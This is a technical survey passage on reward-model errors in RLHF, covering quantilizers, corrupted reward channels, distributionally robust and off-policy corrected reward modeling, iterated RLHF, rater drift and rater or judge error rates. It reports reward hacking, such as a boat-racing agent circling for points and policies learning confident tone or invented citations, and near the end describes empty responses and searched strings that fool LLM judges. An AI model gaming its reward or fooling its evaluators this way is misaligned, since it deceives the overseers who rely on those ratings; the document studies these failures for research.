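A direct cap on the density ratio works for errors of any size. Jessica Taylor built a decision rule on this idea in *Quantilizers* (2016), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. Each output it keeps becomes exactly $1/q$ times as likely and the rest drop to zero. For any harm $c(y)$ that is never negative,

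$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c],$$

since the kept outputs cannot contribute more than all of the harm. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it, sampling from the top 10% costs at most 10 times as much as relying on the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected score under the same cap on the density ratio.

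Best-of-64 returns, on average, an output at the 98.5th percentile of scores. A quantilizer that samples from the top 3.1% reaches the same average percentile, but with a 1% error region its worst-case error rate is 32%, compared with 47% for best-of-64.

The cap also limits excellent outputs. If the base policy solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ solves it at most once in 1,000, however reliably the evaluator recognizes a solution. An unrestrained optimizer with the same evaluator might solve it every time. Caps multiply when a system makes decisions in sequence. Ten successive choices, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the base policy, and MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly. The cap also gives no protection against harm that the base policy commonly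 does.

How small to make $q$ depends on what the evaluator leaves out. The online essay *when to use quantilization* treats the true value of an action as its score plus a hidden effect that the base policy keeps tolerable on average. If the hidden effect is always a loss but can be any size, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed value. Suppose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the base policy's hidden loss averages 0.1. Copying the base policy then guarantees $-0.1$, while sampling from the top 20% guarantees 0.90, from the top 10% 0.76, and from the top 1% $-7.3$. The essay also describes two cases where quantilizing is the wrong choice. If hidden losses have a known maximum, taking the top-scoring action may do better. If hidden benefits can also be unlimited, only imitation keeps a guarantee, because a quantilizer may discard the rare actions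 that made the base policy good on average.

### Two corrupt states

These ceilings don't apply to an agent that has no base policy to stay near. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied such agents in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Their agent moves between states and observes a reward in each, but in some states the observed reward differs from the true one. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The paper measures *regret*, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than an agent that knows the truth.

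Without any assumption about how rewards are corrupted, no agent can reliably learn to do well. For every environment, there is another in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. Whatever the agent gains in one environment it loses in the other, so its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that at most two states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are plentiful. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still lose nearly all the available reward. In their construction, the state with the highest observed reward has the lowest true reward, and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. With 1,000 states that could be corrupt, regret approaches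 0.999 per step, even though only 0.2% of those states are corrupt. A more careful agent, which treats observed reward as evidence about true reward, does no better in the worst case. Without a way to learn which states are corrupt, it still comes to prefer some particular observed reward, which may come from a corrupt state.

One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how valuable showering is. If at most $k$ states are corrupt and the agent can observe each state's reward from more than $2k$ states, a majority vote recovers the true reward. The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it asks, not on which state it asks about. This assumption fits a faulty sensor but not a confident wrong answer that fools every rater who reads it, and Everitt and colleagues say that misevaluations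 by people need different assumptions.

Their other remedy is quantilization. Suppose that a share $f$ of the states is corrupt and that, for any threshold $\delta$, at least a share $1-\delta$ of states shows a reward of $\delta$ or more. The agent picks one of those high-reward states at random. At worst, a fraction $f/(1-\delta)$ of them are corrupt and worth nothing, and the others are worth at least $\delta$, so the average true reward is at least

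$$\delta\left(1-\frac{f}{1-\delta}\right).$$

The best threshold is $1-\sqrt{f}$, which guarantees $(1-\sqrt{f})^2$. With 0.1% of states corrupt, regret is at most 0.06.

They tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had a displayed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, settled on the corrupt tile and collected a true reward of 0.03 or less. A quantilizing agent with the theory's threshold of 0.8 collected 0.05 with one good tile, 0.50 with two and 0.77 with four. The theory's guarantee requires good states to far outnumber corrupt ones, and the grid with one good tile did not meet that condition. Results varied widely between runs because an agent that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays there.

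### How realistic the worst case is

The ceilings depend only on $p$, but actual error rates can differ widely for the same $p$. On the hard prompts from the last section, convincing errors make up 10% of base outputs. Best-of-8 could raise that share to at most 57%, but raised it to only 39% because the rater slightly preferred right answers. On the easy prompts, convincing errors make up 1% of base outputs and the ceiling is 7.7%. The actual rate after best-of-8 is about one in 64,000, because right answers were so common that one of them nearly always won.

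Everitt and colleagues argue that adversarial assumptions are reasonable because, in their motivating examples, the corrupt states are the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption fell at random. But people noticed those examples because they had gone wrong, so they show that the bad case occurs, but not how often. One is a boat-racing game in which the agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished a race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizing agent could probably have chosen from a wide range of winning strategies by giving up about 20% of its observed reward.

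A commenter on *when to use quantilization* asked whether pass/fail grading would have the same effect as quantilizing. It does when the evaluator gives only pass/fail verdicts, because choosing at random among accepted outputs is quantilizing with $q$ equal to the acceptance rate. If the 100 programs from the earlier batch were all attempts at one problem, best-of-n would never exceed that batch's 25% error rate, however large n was. This limit no longer holds when a reward model turns the verdicts into a continuous score, because the model can then rank a wrong accepted program above a right one.

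The KL ceiling on error is even looser in practice, because a policy can move many nats by adopting a new tone or format without producing more errors. At the distances typical of RLHF, a developer therefore cannot rely on the ceiling and has to know which errors evaluators score highly.

### Hedging against a wrong reward

Limiting how far a policy can move restricts good changes as well as bad ones. An alternative is to change the objective to account for errors in the reward. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) considers every reward within some distance of the fitted one and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

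Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, think this is too pessimistic. Their method, DRRO, keeps the same set of plausible rewards but minimizes the worst-case regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and here it reduces to a limit on the total error in the scores for one prompt.

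If three answers have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0 and the budget is 3 points, plain maximization always gives the first answer. DRO gives each answer a third of the time, because its penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, not on which answers score well. DRRO gives them 47%, 40% and 13% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO does at least as well as DRO whenever the fitted scores rank the answers correctly. But in that case plain maximization would already pick the best answer without a hedge, so we learn little about exploitable errors from the theorem.

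During training, DRRO adds a bonus to the reward of some sampled outputs, and the hedge grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The researchers trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and measured progress with a larger reward model. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. Over five runs, the best average improvement on the larger model's score was 1.43 for DRRO, 1.27 for GRPO (a method that compares several sampled outputs for each prompt), 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for DRO. Two ways of pooling several reward models reached 0.94 and 1.00, below plain GRPO.

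This is a modest gain on a small system, and no person judged the outputs. The best points were 27 to 45 nats from the starting policy, far beyond the useful range of the KL ceiling. Wang and colleagues set the initial budget by comparing the two reward models on a pilot set, and they tuned the other settings against a stronger model. A developer whose raters share a blind spot would need a better evaluator than those raters to choose the budget and settings this way.

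## Covariate shift between reward-model data and policy outputs

Hedging limits the damage from a reward model's errors without changing the model. Developers can also try to correct the reward model on the outputs the policy now produces. A reward model usually learns from comparisons of base-policy outputs, but during policy training it must score outputs from a policy that has moved away from the base policy. Statisticians call this mismatch *covariate shift*.

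### What changes and what stays fixed

The standard reference is a paper from 2000 by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Someone fits a predictor on inputs $z$ with labels $c$, then applies it to inputs from a different source. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule that links labels to inputs does not:

$$\text{fitting: } p_0(z)\,p(c \mid z), \qquad \text{use: } p_1(z)\,p(c \mid z).$$

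For a reward model, $z$ is a prompt with two outputs and $c$ is the rater's preference between them. (Liu and colleagues treat the prompt alone as the covariate, which suits the policy, but a reward model takes the output as an input too.) If prompts have distribution $\rho(x)$, then

$$p_0(z) = \rho(x)\,\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2 \mid x), \qquad p_1(z) = \rho(x)\,\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x).$$

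The reward model's training data and the policy's outputs differ only in the policy that produced them. The prompts are the same, and the chance that a rater prefers one given output to another is assumed to be the same. In RLHF, the reward model itself causes the shift, because the policy moves toward whatever the reward model scores highly. In most textbook cases, the shift has a cause other than the model, as when a hospital adopts a diagnostic model built on another hospital's patients.

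### Why more comparisons of the same kind may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama gave a formal account of the problem in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward-model parameters that best predict raters' choices between base-policy outputs, and $\theta^*$ the parameters that best predict their choices between the current policy's outputs. If $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is the average prediction loss on the current policy's outputs, then by definition

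$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta^*).$$

As the number of base-policy comparisons grows, the fitted model approaches $\theta^\circ$ rather than $\theta^*$, so it is an *inconsistent* estimate of the model now needed for training. The policy therefore optimizes the wrong reward, however many of these comparisons the developer collects.

The argument depends on the reward model being unable to represent the raters' true reward. If it could, a single set of parameters would fit best everywhere and the two sides would be equal.

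Suppose raters prefer longer summaries, but only up to a point. Between a 20-word and a 30-word summary they choose the longer one 73% of the time, and between 60 and 70 words they choose it 27% of the time. The reward model can only add a fixed number of points for every ten words. If 99% of the comparisons are between short summaries and 1% between long ones, the best fit predicts that raters will choose the longer summary 72.6% of the time in both cases. A million more comparisons in the same proportions would not change this fit. Training on this reward makes summaries longer without limit, although raters dislike the long ones.

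Real reward models are large neural networks that could easily represent a preference that rises and then falls, so limited data is probably the more serious problem for them. Unlimited base-policy data would eventually include every output the policy can produce, but a developer with 10,000 comparisons will almost certainly not see an output that the base policy produces once in a billion attempts.

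### Reweighting the old comparisons

The developer could fit the model to the right distribution by collecting comparisons of the current policy's outputs, but raters are slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons and count some of them more than others. The formula that gave the error rate under an optimized policy works for a prediction loss too, so each comparison needs a weight equal to the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. The prompt's probability cancels, as does the probability of the rater's verdict, which leaves the product of two density ratios:

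$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

The developer can compute both ratios from the two models without collecting new human judgments. In the summary example, suppose that after some training 90% of pairs are long. Each long comparison then gets a weight of 90 and each short one a weight of 0.1. The refitted model predicts that the longer summary wins 31.5% of the time, so training now shortens the summaries.

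Reweighting costs precision. Among 10,000 comparisons, the 100 long ones carry 90% of the weight, and the refitted model is about as reliable as one fitted to 123 equally weighted comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this. If no weight exceeds $W$, the loss on one comparison never exceeds $C$, and there are $N$ comparisons, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the reweighted model's excess loss is at most

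$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right),$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the reward model is and shrinks as $N$ grows. Without a shift, the same bound holds with $W = 1$. To cancel a largest weight of 90 in the last term, the developer would need 8,100 times as many comparisons. Weights in language models can be far larger, because the KL divergence doubles when each input contains two outputs. A policy 14 nats from its base policy, like one of Stiennon and colleagues' summarizers, is 28 nats away when measured on pairs.

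The full method, *off-policy corrected reward modeling*, works in stages. ("Off-policy" means that the data come from a policy other than the current one.) Each stage has four steps:

1. Compute the weight of every original comparison under the current policy.
2. Refit the reward model with those weights.
3. Reset the part of the training algorithm that predicts future reward, since it learned from the old reward model.
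4. Continue training for 100,000 samples, with the KL penalty now measured from the policy at the start of the stage.

The fourth step matters because the penalty is meant to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and refitting should change that region.

### What the reweighting experiments measured

One experiment used a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a wavy reward, the exact weights, and a reward model with only four hidden units. Ordinary training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. With refitting, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

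The language-model experiments replaced raters with a *gold reward model*, a large reward model (here with 8 billion parameters) whose scores are treated as the truth. It labeled 278,496 pairs of summaries from the supervised policy, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The figures below are the shares of outputs that the gold model scored higher than the dataset's reference answers.

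| Task and policy | Before training | Direct preference optimization | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
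| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. The gains are large on summaries and small on the chatbot task. Refitting added about 100 minutes to a nine-hour run.

It is less clear that the reweighting produced the gains. Exact weights would have been too noisy, so the language-model experiments capped them and then raised them to the power 0.001. With those settings, a comparison that the current policy makes a million times more likely counts only 1.6% more than one it makes a million times less likely. The proof of consistency does not cover weights this flat, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that flattening brings back some bias. Raising the power thirtyfold made no consistent difference. Win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% across the settings, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

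Their ablations point to the KL penalty instead. In single runs on the summarization task, ordinary training reached 59.6%, moving the penalty's reference point without changing the reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from letting the policy move further in steps. The rest may come from the weights, or from fitting a new reward model whose quirks differ from the old one's. No reported ablation refits the reward model with equal weights, which would separate these two explanations. The toy problem is better evidence for the principle than the language-model experiments are.

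### New comparisons in rounds

If the old comparisons contain nothing like the current outputs, reweighting them cannot help, and the developer needs new data. The policy itself is one cheap source. Ackermann and colleagues tried sampling ten answers per prompt, grouping those with the same meaning, and labeling an answer from the largest group as better than one from another group. These labels reward the policy for the answers it already produces most often. The method reached 57.1% on the Pythia 1B summaries, below ordinary training, and its results varied a lot between runs.

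More commonly, the developer trains a policy, has raters compare its outputs, refits the reward model and repeats. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this cycle, using a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million and 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion in place of raters. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and most configurations had eight runs.

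Repeating the process helped. After one round, gold scores collapsed to negative values for policies more than about 200 nats from the starting point. After four rounds, with training restarted from the original policy each time, scores at that distance stayed positive. The gains became small after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the mismatch between the gold scores and the reward model's scores grew again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.

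Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the accumulated data. Fitting the reward model to all of it worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Fitting to an equal-sized sample from every round did slightly better than using only the latest round. By the fourth round, the full dataset is four times as large as either alternative, so its advantage probably comes mostly from its size. When the reward models were small, averaging the old ones did not beat using the newest. With larger reward models, averaging their scores or taking the lowest did almost as well as pooling all the data.

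When each round continued from the last trained policy instead of the original one, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Scores improved every round when training used the same data but restarted from the original policy each time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the outputs. This loss probably also harms the next reward model, since raters learn little from comparing near-identical answers. Starting each round partway between the old starting point and the newly trained policy improved the average score but did not fix the worst runs.

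Ackermann and colleagues also continued from the latest policy, and their results kept improving. They had far more comparisons than Wolf and colleagues, and they set the penalty on policy change at 0.05 rather than 0.0001. The reward scales may differ, but a 500-fold gap is hard to ignore. Continuing from a trained policy may be safe only if that policy has not yet gone badly wrong.

Wolf and colleagues relate these rounds to *performative prediction*, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a fastest-route forecast that becomes wrong when many drivers follow it. A reward model is *performatively stable* if refitting it to the outputs of a policy trained against it gives the same reward model. Repeated refitting is guaranteed to reach a stable reward model under certain conditions, including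 that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs.

Strong optimization breaks that condition. Suppose one output scores 0.01 points above another, and after refitting it scores 0.01 points below. In the ideal solution, the odds between them change by a factor of $e^{0.02/\beta}$. That factor is about 1.5 when $\beta = 0.05$ and $e^{200}$ when $\beta = 0.0001$, so one refit can replace nearly all of the policy's outputs and the next can replace them again.

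### Unlabeled outputs and mislabeled outputs

A stable reward model agrees with raters about the outputs it helped to produce, but the raters may still be wrong about them. New comparisons affect the reward model's disagreements with raters very differently from the raters' own errors.

Suppose nearly all of a base policy's answers are ordinary, but one in 100,000 is a bad answer that repeats the question's key terms dozens of times. A reward model's training set of 10,000 comparisons, with 20,000 answers, will probably include none of these. The reward model has learned from ordinary answers that mentioning the key terms is good, so it extrapolates and scores the repetitive answers 5.5 points above ordinary ones, even though raters would immediately see the problem.

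The other kind of bad answer cites studies that do not exist. These are 1% of answers, so about 200 appear in the comparisons. Raters do not look up the studies, and they prefer these answers to ordinary ones 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score of +2. Experts would prefer an ordinary answer to either bad kind 88% of the time, so both kinds have a true score of −2.

The next step is to train the policy with a penalty coefficient of 0.5, collect new comparisons of the trained policy's outputs, refit the reward model, and train again from the base policy.

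| Answer | Base share | True score | Score in round 1 | Share after round 1 | Score in round 2 | Share after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0 | 0 | 46% | 0 | 64% |
| Repeats key terms (unlabeled) | 0.001% | −2 | +5.5 | 28% | −2 | 0% |
| Cites invented studies (mislabeled) | 1% | −2 | +2 | 26% | +2 | 36% |

The new comparisons eliminate the repetitive answers. But the share of answers with invented studies rises from 26% to 36%, because they no longer compete with the repetitive ones. Further rounds change nothing, since the reward model now matches the raters exactly and is performatively stable. If experts replaced the raters in round 2, the share of answers with invented studies would fall to 0.02%.

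Reweighting does worse on both kinds. The data has no comparisons of repetitive answers to reweight. The 200 answers with invented studies get more weight, so the reward model reproduces the raters' mistake more closely. If the first reward model had been too simple to learn the raters' preference for citations, reweighting could introduce a new error.

The experiments above cannot detect this kind of failure, because the gold reward model is right by definition. Ackermann and colleagues also tested their method with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, in place of the gold model. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a win rate of 57.0%, and their method reached 70.4% with three stages. But GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the training data and judged the results. They found that it slightly favored whichever answer came first, so they showed it each pair in both orders during evaluation.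 If it also favored a confident tone, for example, the policy could have learned that tone and raised its win rate without giving better answers.

To tell whether the reward model is extrapolating badly or the raters are making errors, a developer can have raters judge the current policy's outputs and compare their verdicts with the reward model's scores and with gold labels. Disagreement between the reward model and the raters suggests bad extrapolation, which more comparisons can fix. If the raters disagree with the gold labels, that suggests rater error, and more comparisons from the same raters will only teach the next reward model the same errors.

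### When raters' verdicts change

In the example, the raters made the same mistake in both rounds, so the label rule $p(c \mid z)$ was wrong but constant, and covariate shift still applied. If raters judge the same pair of outputs differently after seeing many optimized ones, the label rule changes and the assumption fails. The probability of the verdict then no longer cancels in the weights, so they need an extra factor, the verdict's current probability divided by its earlier one. The two policies alone don't determine this factor.

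Pooling old and new comparisons, the best strategy in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, can also fail when raters' preferences change. Suppose raters chose a style 70% of the time in an early batch and choose it 40% of the time now. Pooling two batches of equal size gives 55%, so the reward model still favors a style that raters now usually reject. The simulation could not show this because its gold reward model was fixed.

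Human standards change over time. Visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million such votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose when the analysis followed individual voters, identified by network address. In 2024, when the site was busiest, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

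That is reassuring for RLHF based on comparisons, but less so for approval ratings like those from the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study. Voters may have raised their standards or become better at noticing flaws that were always there, so the result does not show that they became less accurate. A rater who has seen a hundred invented studies might start looking studies up, in which case the newest labels are the best and the old ones should be discarded.

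Smaller studies suggest that the problem also affects systems tuned to people's ratings. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas, fitted an automated evaluator to the ratings, and used it to choose ideas for a second round, typically about three weeks later. The new ideas seemed better, but not after correcting for changes in the researchers' standards. The correction relied on one human-written idea that every researcher rated in both rounds, and its score rose by 0.44 points out of 10. That rise was not statistically significant, so the correction is uncertain.

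In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people gave live feedback to agents during training, and in the harder tasks they scored similar behavior quite differently. The proposed explanation is that people reward an agent for trying early on and expect results later, though ordinary inconsistency could produce the same pattern. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) found that by 2023 reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, no longer gave higher scores to papers with more complex vocabulary. Any reward model or judge fitted to earlier reviews would still reward complex vocabulary.

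Zhang and colleagues' idea suggests that showing raters the same outputs in every round could detect such drift. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on a large scale. They estimated the monthly change in harshness from pairs that did not include a given model, then subtracted it from the votes on that model. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction worked because the drift was nearly the same for every model. If raters learned to recognize a trick that one policy often uses, they would become harsher on that policy alone, and fixed reference outputs without the trick would not reveal the change.

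## How rater accuracy changes with task difficulty and answer style

The worked examples in earlier sections used assumed error rates for raters, such as 5% on plainly wrong answers and 90% on convincing ones. Researchers have measured actual rates by having people or language models judge a fixed set of outputs and counting the verdicts that disagree with gold labels. No policy trains on these verdicts, so the rates describe evaluators before optimization begins.

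Raters' error rates depend on the question, the model that wrote the answer, and how the answer is written. Training usually keeps the prompts fixed, so a policy cannot raise its score by moving to questions that raters judge badly, but it can change its answers to exploit any difference in how raters treat two answers to the same question.

### People checking easy and hard answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked people to mark language models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant (a refusal or a non-answer). They recruited the participants, mostly non-experts, through the survey site Prolific. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science, and reworking text and data. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which estimated the percentage of people who would fail it, based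 on what participants in a separate study expected.

The models made more mistakes on harder questions, but participants did not reject more of the answers to those questions. Participants could tell when a question was hard but still often approved wrong answers to it. The rate of wrong approvals was low enough for safe use only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams.

Some questions, such as anagrams, are hard to answer but easy to check. "Elmtweoascnednkg" has a difficulty of 97, but anyone given "acknowledgements" can compare the letters in a minute. Naming the most populous city within 27 km of Toronto has a difficulty of 92, and checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving one.

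The models in this study are from 2020 to 2023, so their error rates are outdated. The finding about people is less likely to be outdated, although experts might have done better than these participants.

### Experts and marked errors

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled long solutions in which experts had marked the errors, then measured how well other experts and eight language models from 2024 and 2025 could tell right from flawed. They report F1 scores. If a rater approves $TP$ right items and $FP$ flawed ones, and rejects $FN$ right ones, then

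$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

A perfect rater scores 1. A rater who approves everything can also score well if most items are right, so the last column below gives the score that rater would get on the items the experts judged.

| Material | Right / flawed items judged by experts | Experts | Best model | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 62 / 160 | 0.548 | 0.937 | 0.437 |
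| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 319 / 633 | 0.890 | 0.970 | 0.502 |
| Sentences about US law | 223 / 196 | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.695 |
| Sentences about Lojban, an invented language | 83 / 98 | 0.921 | 0.903 | 0.629 |
| Sentences about surgery | 129 / 39 | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.869 |
| Python programs | 316 / 317 | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.666 |

The programmers misjudged only about 10 of 633 programs. The surgeons' 0.940 looks almost as good, but approving every sentence would have scored 0.869.

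The medical result is the worst by far. A single clinician had an F1 score of 0.548, not much better than approving everything, and correctly described the error in 34% of the flawed answers, compared with 80% for the best model. The F1 score alone doesn't show how many flawed answers the clinician approved. A clinician could score 0.548 by approving all the right answers and 64% of the flawed ones, or by approving three quarters of the right answers and 38% of the flawed ones. The questions were chosen adversarially, and the gold labels came from several clinicians, so a panel would probably have done better than one person.

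Experts also did badly when an argument about a program reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. They identified the flaw in 26% of 314 such arguments, compared with 60% of all the flawed arguments. The best model managed 40%. Experts disagreed about what the flaws were, so some of these misses may reflect ambiguous arguments. Still, people seem less likely to find a mistake in the reasoning when the conclusion is correct, which matters when a policy is rated on its explanations as well as its answers.

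The rows differ in subject, in length and in who did the judging, so they do not isolate the effect of difficulty.

### Judges on hard problems

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated difficulty from the other factors by using language models as judges. Fifteen models each wrote 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. The same models then judged a sample of the answers, half of them right where possible, by writing out their reasoning and giving a verdict without seeing the correct answer. The study measured a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it.

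Harder problems mainly made judges reject more right answers, while the judges' rate of wrong approvals showed no consistent trend with difficulty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites rejection rates for right answers of 49.0% in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. These figures probably describe GPT-4o, because that is the judge whose wrongful rejections Zhou, Xu and colleagues analyzed by difficulty.

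The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so judges whose own solutions were wrong rejected correct answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained this mistake.

On hard reasoning questions with few answer options, judges did worse than coin-flipping. Suppose the options are A, B and C, the right one is A, and the judge believes it is B. The judge rejects every right answer and approves the wrong answers that chose B, which are about half of all wrong answers. A policy trained on these verdicts would get more reward for wrong answers than for right ones.

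By contrast, two judges that reasoned at length before answering also caught more errors on easier problems, so difficulty affected both kinds of mistake for them. Difficulty affects accuracy even when judges are given the correct answer. On one such benchmark, cited by Gupta and Joshi, general-purpose language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items and the best systems lost 8.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

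The strength of the model that wrote the answer had a much larger effect on wrong approvals. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B approved 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

Stronger models tend to fail on harder problems, which might have explained the difference. Zhou, Xu and colleagues ruled this out by comparing only problems that all 15 models had answered incorrectly at least once, using one wrong answer per model on each problem. The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge.

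Their explanation is that weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic wrong or never stating a final answer. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason coherently to a wrong conclusion. A separate language model scanned 98,782 wrong answers and found fewer visible mistakes in those written by stronger models.

Faulty gold labels could account for part of the drop. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked models' apparent errors by hand. On most of the benchmarks that leading models had nearly mastered, more than half of these errors came from wrong labels or bad questions. On one benchmark, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9 after cleaning. Strong models make few real errors, so wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent ones, and a judge is right to approve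 a correct answer that was labeled wrong.

If the judge approves every right answer and the labels on Llama's wrong answers are all correct, three-quarters of Qwen3-32B's apparent errors would have to be mislabeled right answers to explain the whole drop. If half were mislabeled, the judge would still have approved 66% of the real errors. The scan for visible mistakes cannot show how many were mislabeled, because right answers would also contain few visible mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues used several checkers to avoid marking right answers wrong, so the effect is probably real but may be somewhat smaller than in the raw figures.

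Approved answers can be more reliable even when the judge's false positive rate is higher. Suppose the weaker model is right 30% of the time and the stronger one 80%, and the judge approves every right answer. With the false positive rates above, 57% of the weaker model's approved answers are right, and 83% of the stronger model's. Keeping only approved answers therefore raises accuracy by 27 points for the weaker model and 3 points for the stronger one.

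On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o cut the gap between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 from 10.3 points to 2.5. For the strongest models, filtering never added more than about 10 points, and GPT-4o was hardly better than a judge with 7 billion parameters.

None of these models had been trained against the judges. If training makes a policy more capable, its remaining errors are likely to become harder to catch, even if it never learns to exploit the evaluator. Any exploitation would add to the difficulty.

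### Answer style

Style can change how raters judge an answer without changing whether the answer is right. Raters often use style as a clue to quality, and it may be a good one until a policy trains on their ratings.

Suppose the base policy sounds confident in 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A hurried rater who approves exactly the confident answers has a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 30%. If the policy learns to sound confident every time, the rater approves everything and the false positive rate rises to 100%. The rater's rule was sensible for the base policy, but confidence no longer helps the rater tell right answers from wrong ones.

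Copied text, complex vocabulary and agreement with the user, which earlier sections discussed, may all work in this way.

Training may also make models express doubt less often. In the 2024 study, models tuned to follow instructions gave fewer non-answers than the raw versions and more wrong answers that looked sensible, which are harder for raters to catch than refusals. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues suggest that tuning has usually penalized answers that hedge. Raters cannot be the only cause, because the BLOOM models showed the same change after tuning on example tasks without human ratings.

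Language models used as judges respond to much cruder features. Gupta and Joshi describe attacks in which a judge approved a response containing only a colon. Other empty responses in the attacks included single symbols and stock opening phrases. How easily judges are fooled varies a lot. On average, Llama-3-70B approved 80.6% of these responses and Qwen2.5-72B approved 66.8%, while GPT-4o approved 14.6% and the reasoning model o1 approved 6.0%. Another study searched for strings that would fool each judge and pushed false positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, although more realistic strings worked much less well. People would not approve a colon, so these rates cannot be used as estimates for human raters.

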